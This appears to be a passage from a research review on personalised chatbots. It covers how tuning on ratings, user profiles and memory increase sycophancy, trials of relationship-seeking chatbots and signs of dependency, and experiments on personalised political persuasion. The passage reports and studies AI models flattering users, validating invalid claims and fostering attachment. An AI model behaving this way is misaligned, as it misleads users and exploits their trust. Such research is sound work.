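Tuning on ratings clearly helped, but most of the benefit didn't depend on knowing who the user was. The pooled model achieved three quarters of the personalised model's gain over the base model, and tuning to the individual added only 1.46 points out of 100. Judging by the final rankings, a participant would place the personalised model above the pooled one about 51% of the time. When asked what a weekly subscription would be worth, participants bid about 10 cents more for the personalised model, though no money changed hands.

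The gain may be small because people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, at least in short conversations. If these participants had been as sharply divided as the users in the earlier example, where pooling served two in five badly, the personalised model should have done much better. But the embedding was also based on only 46 ratings from two years earlier. A company with thousands of recent reactions from each user might gain much more.

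Including the description in the prompt made the model less popular than the base model. The researchers hadn't optimised their prompts, and they note that the larger models in commercial chatbots probably make better use of such information.

Participants' behaviour during the conversations poorly predicted what they said they liked. The researchers recorded which model each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. These measures identified the participant's stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four models. A chatbot trained on such behaviour could learn something quite different from one trained on ratings.

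### The part played by length

Participants liked longer answers. First answers averaged 262 characters from the prompted model, 306 from the base model and 355 from the two tuned models. For every extra 100 characters, the odds that a participant chose an answer were 1.57 times as high.

When the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled model's odds of winning the first choice, relative to the base model, fell from 1.31 to 1.02, so length explained almost all of its early advantage. The personalised model's odds fell from 1.46 to 1.14, which left it a small advantage. The prompted model's odds rose from 0.80 to 0.98.

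In the rankings after the full conversation, the personalised model's lead over the pooled one disappeared with the same adjustment, and both had 1.19 times the base model's odds of coming first. However, the adjustment may remove too much of the difference. People keep talking to a model they like, so a long conversation can result from their preference as well as cause it.

A preference for longer answers can be reasonable. PRISM instructed its models to stay under 50 words, and at that length another sentence can easily make an answer more useful. The preference would make less sense if training carried it over to answers that were already several pages long.

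### Sycophancy and relationship-seeking

Tuning also changed the style of the answers. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, graded every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy meant agreeing too much, giving unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant giving concrete, tailored content, and opinionatedness meant taking clear positions.

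The table shows how much tuning changed each trait and how large a change in rating was associated with one extra point of that trait, holding the other traits and length constant.

| Trait | Change after tuning | Rating points per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no detectable link |

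Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of what participants were rewarding. Greater specificity would account for about 2.2 rating points, about twice as much as sycophancy, at 1.1. Extra length would account for 1.9 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. Together, these four make up about 6 of the roughly 7 points that separated the two tuned models from the other two.

These are correlations, so they can't show what caused the ratings. A participant who was already enjoying a conversation may have drawn friendlier replies from the model. The rise in sycophancy was also modest. Even the personalised model, which scored highest on all three rewarded traits, averaged only 3.1 out of 10 for sycophancy.

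The researchers also checked whether flattery spread between the tuned models and the participants. When a model's reply scored one point higher for sycophancy, the participant's next message scored 0.06 points higher on a similar scale, which measured praise of the model and unwarranted agreement with it. When a participant's message scored one point higher, the model's reply scored 0.15 points higher.

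This is a feedback loop, but the models had very little effect on how participants behaved. About 90% of conversations received the lowest possible score for participants flattering the model, and participants didn't flatter the tuned models noticeably more than the others. They did reveal slightly more about themselves to the personalised model, scoring 2.63 out of 10 for self-disclosure against 2.48 with the base model. This change in behaviour during a conversation of a few minutes need not reflect any change in what they wanted.

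### Where simulated users fell short

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the participant's demographic details, a description of their values, and their own statement of how an AI should behave. In one version, it read the real conversations and ranked the models. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

On average, the simulated users ranked the models much as people had, but they were far worse at predicting individuals. The simulated user picked the same favourite as the real participant 40% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% by chance. People are inconsistent too, so perfect prediction isn't a fair standard. A participant's ratings and rankings, given minutes apart, agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time.

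Some of the simulated user's errors came from the models' positions rather than from taste. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the model in the last position best 7% of the time. Real participants only slightly preferred the last position.

The simulated users also behaved differently in conversation. They preferred familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while real participants raised abortion, immigration and recent news. They flattered the models much more, scoring 3.4 out of 10 against 1.2 for people. The models' replies to them were also more sycophantic, by 0.41 points. The feedback loop partly reversed, with the model becoming slightly less flattering when a simulated user became more flattering.

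This is a reason for caution about the details of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, more than about their general result. Simulated users can apparently show which kind of chatbot people will like on average. They are much less reliable at predicting which person will reward which answer, and the finding that a chatbot can single out a susceptible minority depends on getting that right. GPT-4o is now an old model, and researchers have since trained simulators specifically to imitate people, so newer simulators may do better.

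### Two years of stated preferences

The returning participants also provided rare direct evidence on whether people's wishes about AI change. Although 92% still endorsed the statements they had written in 2023, 47% edited them when invited to, changing about 121 characters on average. Some only corrected their spelling, while others added exceptions to a rule or asked for better evidence.

The researchers used a language model to extract the separate wishes in each statement and sorted them into 20 groups. Only requests for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants, an increase of about 40 people.

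Using AI may have made people want more personal AI, but the data can't test this because there was no comparison group whose use stayed low. About 76% of participants used chatbots more often than in 2023, and only 4% used them less. Over the same two years, chatbots improved, companies introduced memory features, and people talked about AI much more. Any of these changes could have affected what people asked for, even among those who rarely used a chatbot.

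Comparing heavy users with light users wouldn't solve the problem, since people who want personal guidance may use chatbots more for that reason. Timing is another problem, because participants edited their statements after nearly an hour of comparing models, during which the researchers repeatedly asked them which model felt most personalised. Those questions alone could have led some participants to add personalisation to their statements.

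The stability is equally hard to interpret. Nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't return, and those who did may have been unusually content with AI. The chatbots could also have kept people's wishes from changing, as Charlie's therapy chatbot did. Among those who returned, though, the data rule out a large, general change in what people say they want from AI.

### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

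Participants also rated six ways of personalising a chatbot for usefulness, comfort and whether each would leave them in control. These ratings express meta-preferences, which are preferences about how a system may learn a person's preferences.

Participants were much happier with active methods, in which the user deliberately tells the system something, than with passive ones, in which the system infers things about the user. Active methods averaged 74.2 out of 100, with written instructions at about 76 and ratings of answers at about 73. Passive methods averaged 52.5, with chat history at 64, demographic details at 61, psychological characteristics at 50, and facial expressions or eye movements at 36.

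Chatbot memory usually draws on chat history. Participants thought chat history was fairly useful but felt less comfortable with it and less in control. They found ratings among the most acceptable sources of information, but tuning on ratings made the models more sycophantic.

### Do raters reward agreement?

A simple explanation for that increase is that people like a chatbot to agree with them, so training on their choices produces one that does. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta on three other collections of human choices. They counted agreement as sycophantic only if the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

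A language model first judged whether each claim a user had made was valid. It then rated the answer on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. It agreed with human graders about 92% of the time on whether an answer was sycophantic.

The three collections came from different kinds of raters. Chatbot Arena is an open website where users compare answers from two models and vote. For HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic asked paid workers to choose the more helpful answer. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative.

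| Collection | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters had a weak preference for agreement, and some of it was appropriate. When the user's factual claim was valid, the gap in favor of agreement was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but in those cases raters were choosing the correct answer. The gap was also larger when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement.

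Claims that deserve correction are a better test of whether raters reward flattery. For moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, where it was larger than the gap for valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human choices don't teach flattery in general. That seems right for the three collections together, but Chatbot Arena's users did reward misplaced validation on moral questions.

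Besides collecting human ratings, developers use language models to grade answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether well-meaning criteria could accidentally reward agreement. They had a Claude model write criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

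They then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria, and another on criteria that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%. The difference was small but was in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had picked those values because they expected this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results. The experiment therefore shows that such criteria can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in practice.

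### Profiles and memory

A model can also become more agreeable without further training, because it has information about the user. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages from 953 invented users. Each message is designed to get the model to endorse a doubtful claim. In one, a high-school student has built a college essay around an unsupported statistic and, three days before the deadline, asks whether the approach is sound.

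Fourteen models answered the messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, from about 22%. The rate went up for every model, but the increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Several comparisons suggest that the profile's content mattered. A different user's profile made little difference. Without a profile, a long technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, and a long conversation typical of the user raised it by only about 2 points. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question.

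These tests were deliberately difficult. The researchers designed the messages around the invented users' characteristics, so the profile was always relevant, whereas real profiles are patchier. SycoDrift also contains no claims that are simply true, so it can't show whether a profile makes a model worse at recognising errors or just more likely to agree with everything.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

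Without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile that a language model had distilled from the student's conversations raised this by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

The full conversations had much less effect than the profiles made from them, adding 12 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 2 for Claude. Llama 4 Scout was the exception, at 25 points. Long conversations that had nothing to do with the user also made some models more agreeable, Gemini by 9 points and Llama by 15. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the facts in it.

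*Recalling Too Well* (2026), which compares memories extracted from chats with the chats themselves, supports part of this explanation. Models given extracted memories were sycophantic about 2.4 times as often on science questions, and 1.6 times as often on moral ones, as models given the chats. The wording of the memory prompt had a smaller effect. Models given summaries of the chats were less sycophantic than those given extracted memories, however short the summaries were. How agreeable memory makes a chatbot therefore depends partly on how a developer stores and presents it.

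Jain and colleagues also studied whether models adopted users' political views. Students rated how closely the models' explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views. Access to past conversations made no difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could correctly guess the student's politics. A chatbot therefore needs to know something about users to echo their views, though it can tell them they did nothing wrong without that knowledge.

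*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalisation made most of the nine models tested more emotionally supportive and less direct when they judged moral dilemmas, but didn't consistently change whom they blamed. This may conflict less with Jain and colleagues' results than it seems to, because they would count a sympathetic, indirect answer as sycophantic if it left out criticism, even if it didn't declare the user innocent.

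### How the findings fit together

Training can amplify a weak preference, as in the earlier example of answers A and B. This may explain why tuning on ratings made models more sycophantic even though raters only weakly prefer agreement. When the two answers in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, or odds of about 1.43 to 1.

If a model gives agreeable answers half the time at first, full training would raise their share to 67% with $\beta$ at 0.5, the value in *PRISM-X*, and to 97% with $\beta$ at 0.1. The weak preference that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with the modest rise in *PRISM-X*, and a developer who used a lower $\beta$ could get a much larger rise.

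Some of that rise may also have been harmless. The grader in *PRISM-X* was told to look for excessive agreement but had no separate assessment of whether the participant was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues might have counted some of the same replies as warranted. But even when agreement is warranted, a model that raters keep rewarding for confirming true claims may learn to confirm claims whether or not they are true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train models on the three collections to test it.

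The raters' situation probably matters too. PRISM participants rated answers to their own messages, and the project asked them to discuss their values and controversial subjects. Their situation resembled that of Chatbot Arena users, who showed the strongest preference for validation on moral questions.

The results for profiles are harder to reconcile. The prompted model in *PRISM-X* had a description of the user, yet it scored lowest of the four for sycophancy, while all 14 models in the Meta study became more agreeable when they received a profile. The prompted model may have scored low partly because it gave the shortest answers, and longer answers tended to score higher for sycophancy. The results may also differ because SycoDrift's messages were written to invite agreement, whereas people in *PRISM-X* talked about whatever they liked within each topic. The descriptions differed too,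 since some of those in *PRISM-X* drew on what participants had asked of an AI, which commonly included honesty and freedom from bias. A profile that records a wish for honest answers may have a very different effect from one that records only who the user is.

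## Randomised trials of personalised chatbots

Participants in *PRISM-X* compared models for about an hour, which showed what they liked, but an hour was too short to show whether using the models they liked would change their preferences. Testing that requires a longer study with a comparison group. If researchers randomly assign who gets a personalised chatbot, the groups should be alike at the start, so personalisation is the most likely cause of any later difference. Any claim that personalisation changed people's preferences needs the group without it as a baseline.

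The main trials so far gave some models notes about the person they were talking to, but did not update any model's weights based on participants' ratings or replies. These trials can therefore show the effects of giving a chatbot information about someone, but not the effects of also training it on that person's reactions to produce answers that score well.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

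The most detailed evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether participants discussed their emotional lives or UK policy.

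Only the memory counts as personalisation, because everyone assigned to a given style got the same version of it. But the style is also relevant, because tuning the models in *PRISM-X* on people's ratings made them more relationship-seeking.

The researchers controlled the chatbot's style by applying activation steering, the technique behind UPSHIFT, to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They had language models write pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and self-revealing, the other formal and distant. They used a variant of DPO to train a vector $v$ so that adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made distant ones more likely. During a conversation, the system added $\lambda v$ to the hidden state at one layer, with $\lambda$ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as if it were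 invested in the user, while at $\lambda = -1$ it was cold and formal.

The researchers used a steering vector instead of a written instruction because users can persuade a chatbot to ignore its instructions. When the researchers simulated such attempts, prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. The vector also affected flattery. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as $\lambda$ increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range of $\lambda$ than the trial used. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

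After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions ($\lambda$ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones ($\lambda$ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from participants finding the latter more engaging over time. They found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

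### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can persist while liking fades, as when a gambler keeps going back to a machine that she enjoys less each month. Kirk and colleagues suspected that relationship-seeking chatbots might have a milder effect of the same kind.

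The researchers measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the chatbot. They measured wanting mainly by asking participants each week whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. This sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Over the month, it rose by about 2 points a week in the trial as a whole, while participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Both changes were faster with more relationship-seeking versions.

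Most of the rise in sadness came in the fourth week, when the study ended along with that week's conversations. Part of the increase may therefore be a response to the study ending. Sadness is also an indirect sign of wanting, since people can be sad that something is over without planning to do it again.

A closer measure of what participants wanted was how likely they said they were to seek companionship from AI in the future, on a scale from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this". After a month, people who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 5.8 points higher than people who had used a relationship-avoiding one, adjusting for their answers beforehand. The subject of the conversations had at least as large an effect, with people assigned to emotional topics scoring 7.5 points higher than people assigned to politics.

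A further 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot and answered the same question about a month later. The chatbot's style had no detectable effect on their answers, which suggests that the shift takes repeated use. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-session or four-week study, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence. In one such comparison, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot before its servers shut down, which took extra time for no extra pay. In the four-week study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session.

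Kirk and colleagues also fitted trend lines to each participant's liking and wanting. Both rose for 45% of participants, both fell for 18%, and liking rose while wanting fell for 14%. For the other 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. About one more person showed this last pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotions with a warm chatbot and people who discussed politics with a cold one, at one more person for every 11.

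"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The classification considers only whether each line rises or falls, so it puts someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while her sadness rose slightly in the same category as someone who could hardly bear to stop. The line for wanting is also based on at most four answers per person. The difference between chatbots is more convincing than the "dependency" label because participants were assigned to chatbots at random.

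### Training on first impressions

Developers often train chatbots on judgements of single answers or short conversations, which is when a relationship-seeking style appeals most. In this trial, the style's advantage was 11 points in the first session, but it averaged 7.4 points over the month and was 4 points by the end.

Collecting ratings later would weaken the pressure towards warmth but not reverse it, because the warmer versions were still ahead in the last session. At the same rate, the gap would have taken about 11 more sessions to close, but the trial can't show whether it would have kept closing. It also can't show whether people's tastes had changed or they were just bored with a familiar style. Another conversation after a long break might have helped to distinguish the two.

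Kirk and colleagues also plotted dose-response curves, which show how each effect changed with the amount of warmth, $\lambda$. Appeal, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at 0.5. Appeal was lower at 1, perhaps because people found the strongest version excessive.

A developer who cared only about good ratings would therefore tend to choose the version that also raised demand for AI companions the most. This could happen without the developer intending it or the chatbot being rewarded for it. Similarly, the recommender strengthened a taste without gaining from the change.

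Some commercial models may already be fairly close to that setting. The researchers graded replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased over that period. The median 2025 model matched their steered model at a $\lambda$ of about 0.28. This doesn't show that training on ratings caused the increase, since developers also choose their chatbots' personalities deliberately.

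### What memory changed

Half of the participants were assigned to a chatbot with memory. GPT-4o summarised each of their conversations, and the system added the summaries to the chatbot's prompt with an instruction to use them. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, these participants gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the group without memory.

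Memory nevertheless had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the chatbot. It did lead them to rate the chatbot 3 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, and to rate AI assistants in general as 4.5 points more conscious. The relationship-seeking style had much larger effects on these two ratings, at 14.5 and 11 points.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that a warm manner can create an illusion of personalisation. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version thought it was considerably more personalised than did those with a relationship-avoiding version. This could explain why real memory added little to the warm versions, but it doesn't explain as well why memory didn't make the cold versions more appealing.

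*MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a stress-management chatbot that remembered measurements from a wearable device. Compared with a control group whose chatbot lacked this memory, participants found it more personal and were less likely to doubt that it understood them, but they didn't rate its recommendations significantly higher.

### Five days of relationship advice

A chatbot can also be given a detailed profile of its user before they first talk. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared this approach with memory. All participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. Over the next five days, 992 of them completed daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships with other people.

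The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. The control version received no information about the participant. The memory version received a growing summary of their earlier conversations, and the survey version received a language model's summary of their questionnaire answers. Participants rated both personalised versions as clearly more personalised than the control.

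Most outcomes were similar across the three chatbots. Participants felt about equally close to each, described their conversations as equally intimate and had equally little regret about sharing information. Personalisation also didn't make people more likely to accept bad suggestions in a task where they listed possible uses for a paperclip and could consult an AI assistant. Half of the assistant's 20 suggestions were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal, and all three groups accepted similar numbers of these. The memory group accepted about half a plausible suggestion more, on average, than the control group, though the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

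Many of the participants' answers changed over the five days, whichever chatbot they used. They came to see their chatbot as more competent and more useful, and felt closer to it. They also became more accepting of people having friendships with AI and sharing intimate information with it.

All three groups in the trial used AI, so random assignment supports conclusions about the differences between them, but not about what caused the changes they shared. People who spent five days writing about their relationships in a diary might also have come to find personal disclosure more acceptable. Answering the same questions every day can also change people's answers.

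### Taking advice and asking other people

Personalisation initially made people less willing to take advice. After the first conversation, participants rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, that they would act on what the chatbot had told them that day. The memory group scored 0.34 points lower than the control group, and the survey group 0.39 points lower. Willingness then rose in all three groups. It rose fastest in the survey group, which had closed about half of its gap with the control group by the fifth day. The memory group's willingness did not rise significantly faster than the control group's.

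Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them before they know it. That could explain the result for the survey group, but in the first session the memory version had no stored information about users yet. It differed from the control version only in its instructions, which included long guidance on how to personalise. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that those instructions may explain the difference. Some of the apparent reaction to personal information may therefore be a reaction to how a chatbot writes when told to personalise.

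Akbulut and colleagues also had participants rate, before and after the five days, how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, or a chatbot for advice on personal issues. They report that comfort with asking people fell in the control and memory groups, while comfort with asking friends and experts held steady in the survey group. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking any of the human advisers.

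The chatbot could have caused the fall, but so could the assigned topics, which might make anyone warier of asking other people for help. On the third day, participants discussed setting boundaries with someone in their life, and a suggested starting point was a relationship that drained their energy. On the fourth, they recalled being wronged or hurt by someone. On the fifth, they planned a difficult conversation and gave their final ratings straight afterwards.

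The question about chatbots also changed. At the start it was about chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and at the end it was about the one the participant had been using all week. People may simply be more comfortable with a chatbot they know than with chatbots in general.

Comparing the survey group with the control group avoids both problems, because the two groups had the same topics and questions. The survey group's comfort with asking an expert, minus its comfort with the chatbot, was 0.30 points higher than the control group's. The equivalent difference for friends was 0.25 points, which was not statistically significant after correction. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so is harder to treat as a substitute for a person, but they didn't test this explanation. The difference was small and appeared with only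 one kind of personalisation, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a product around it.

### Personalised political arguments

The chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' policy conversations argued for one side, but the outcomes described above don't measure whether it persuaded anyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested the common worry that a chatbot could use what it knows about someone to change her mind, in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a language model instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

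The researchers personalised the models in several ways. In one experiment, they put the participant's initial opinion and her reasons for it in the prompt. In another, they fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with this information and details such as age, gender and political party.

They also built a personalised reward model that predicted how far a reply would move the participant's opinion, not how highly she would rate it. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the chatbot drafted $k$ replies (12 in one experiment and 20 in another) and sent the one with the highest predicted effect:

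$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_i,\; i \le k} \hat{R}(y_i \mid c, z).$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far and $z$ is the information about the participant. In a random half of conversations the reward model didn't receive $z$, so comparing the two halves shows how much the personal information added.

Personalisation made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Across all methods, it moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by about 9 points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Using a reward model to choose replies added about as much for open-source models and less for commercial ones.

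Adapting to a person may still be useful despite these results. Even a model with no profile could read what the participant wrote and respond to her objections, so the comparison measures only what extra information adds to a conversation that is already responsive. A reward model that picks from 20 drafts is also limited by what those drafts contain. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make better use of the same information.

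### Why earlier studies found more

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in total, that used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write short advertisements and appeals tailored to people's personalities or moral values. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

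Many of those effects concern whether people liked one message more than another. In the first study, GPT-3 wrote an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted participants were, the more likely they were to judge the first advertisement more effective. This shows that GPT-3 could write to suit a personality, but not that the matching advertisement made anyone want an iPhone more than a generic one would have.

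In the last study, researchers used existing personality scores for 297 people to generate each person a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, and compared these with generic versions. People who saw the personalised Rome advertisement before the generic one said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw the generic one first. Personalising the advertisement for trainers made no significant difference to what people would pay or how effective they found it. In an earlier study where each person saw only one iPhone advertisement, people found a message matched to their personality more effective, but it didn't significantly raise what they would pay.

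The two lines of research can both be right because Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive a message seemed, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far opinions moved. A message can feel well suited to its reader without changing her opinion. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also found an advantage for matching political advertisements to personality, but it too relied on how persuasive people thought the advertisements were.

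The length of the exchange may also matter, though it can't be the whole explanation. A profile could help a short advertisement more than it helps a chatbot, which can ask people what they care about. But in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write individual political messages using people's personal data, and found them no more persuasive than untargeted ones.

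Teeny and Matz objected that this result didn't rule out AI improving personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, since they had tested one model and one way of prompting it. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, Teeny also argues that AI has made tailored messages cheap and quick to produce. Even a slight effect from tailoring would then matter, because a company or campaign could use it on everyone. The evidence so far favours Hackenburg and colleagues on political opinions, because their experiments were far larger and measured opinions before and after. The question is more open for holidays and other purchases.

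### Which of these changes are changes in preference?

Most of the outcomes in these trials are not preferences. The view that AI seems conscious is a belief. Agreement with a policy is an attitude, which can change because a person's beliefs have changed. For example, someone who comes to support a rail subsidy after hearing that it will halve fares may still want the same things as before. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims, about a fifth of which were inaccurate.

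Saying goodbye to a chatbot and telling it personal facts are behaviours that might become habits, but five days or even four weeks is a short time in which to find out. Willingness to act on advice mostly reflects trust in the adviser.

Economists treat willingness to pay as a stated preference, so the Rome result is relevant. But the advertisement for extraverts promised nightlife and new friends, while the generic one described history, food and famous sights. An extravert who read the tailored version may just have learned that the trip offered something she already liked.

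Comfort with an adviser looks more like a preference when it is compared with comfort with another adviser. The gap between experts and the chatbot was smaller in the survey group, which suggests that people in this group might choose differently if they needed help, although nobody gave them that choice. If the result holds up, it would be an induced shift towards human experts, relative to an unpersonalised chatbot.

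The strongest candidate for a change in preference is the increased intention to seek companionship from AI. It concerns choices beyond the trial, and Kirk and colleagues could compare randomly assigned groups while adjusting for earlier answers. However, the baseline was a deliberately cold chatbot, which may have put some people off. Two thirds of participants hadn't used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, so some may have been finding out what it was like. Asking people to choose between AI and a human would be more direct, and *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial of preferences for AI emotional support.

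That increase came from the chatbot's style and the subject of conversation, both of which the researchers chose. It is evidence that a chatbot can change what people say they will want, but not that fitting the chatbot to each person causes the change. The memory versions adapted, because each day's summary shaped the next day's replies, but they had no score to raise. The personalised reward model had a score that rewarded changing people's minds, but the researchers had trained it on other people's conversations, and it did not learn from the current participant.

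To test whether a chatbot changes the preferences it is trained on, researchers could give each participant a chatbot that keeps training on that participant's ratings for several months. A comparison group would use chatbots trained just as much, but on a stranger's ratings. Both groups would be given the same choices at the start, at the end and after a break, including some between the chatbot and a human.

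## Randomised trials of agreeable and supportive chatbots

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings could change their preferences in two steps. The ratings would make the chatbot more agreeable and more like a friend, and talking to it would then change what its users want. *PRISM-X* found a modest version of the first step. Several trials published in 2026 test the second step using chatbots with traits that users rate highly. They give some participants a supportive or flattering chatbot and others a neutral one, a critical one or a human listener, then compare the groups.

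Kirk and colleagues did something similar with their relationship-seeking chatbots, but they measured interest in AI companionship without asking participants to choose between AI and people.

### A chatbot or a stranger

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* includes two experiments that did offer this choice. Participants described an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with another participant or with a chatbot. About two thirds picked the chatbot. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their choice, and told them whether it was a human or a chatbot. Each pair chatted by text for five minutes. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and it had the same instructions as the human listeners to be supportive and empathetic.

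Afterwards, participants said whether they would rather talk to a human stranger or an AI companion next time. Of the 529 people who had talked to a chatbot, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a person. The difference appeared whether people had first wanted AI or a human. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that experiencing something makes a person more likely to choose it later, even if they didn't choose it the first time.

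Most of that gap seems to have come from the human conversations. Before the conversation, 67.7% of the chatbot group and 62.2% of the human group wanted AI, according to the paper's counts. The chatbot group therefore moved about 2 points towards AI, while the human group moved about 17 points away from it. The before and after questions weren't identical, since one was about a conversation minutes away and the other about some future experience. Even so, the experiments support the claim that talking to a kind stranger makes people want to talk to strangers at least as well as they support the claim that talking to a chatbot makes people want chatbots.

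### What people learned in five minutes

The participants may simply have found out what each kind of partner was like. Before the conversation, they rated both on seven-point scales. They expected a human to be more emotionally supportive than AI, by 0.79 points, and AI to be less judgemental than a human, by 1.32 points. These two expectations were the best predictors of whom they chose, in a model of the form

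$$\log\frac{P(\text{human})}{P(\text{AI})} = c + b_1\,\Delta_{\text{support}} + b_2\,\Delta_{\text{non-judgement}} + \cdots$$

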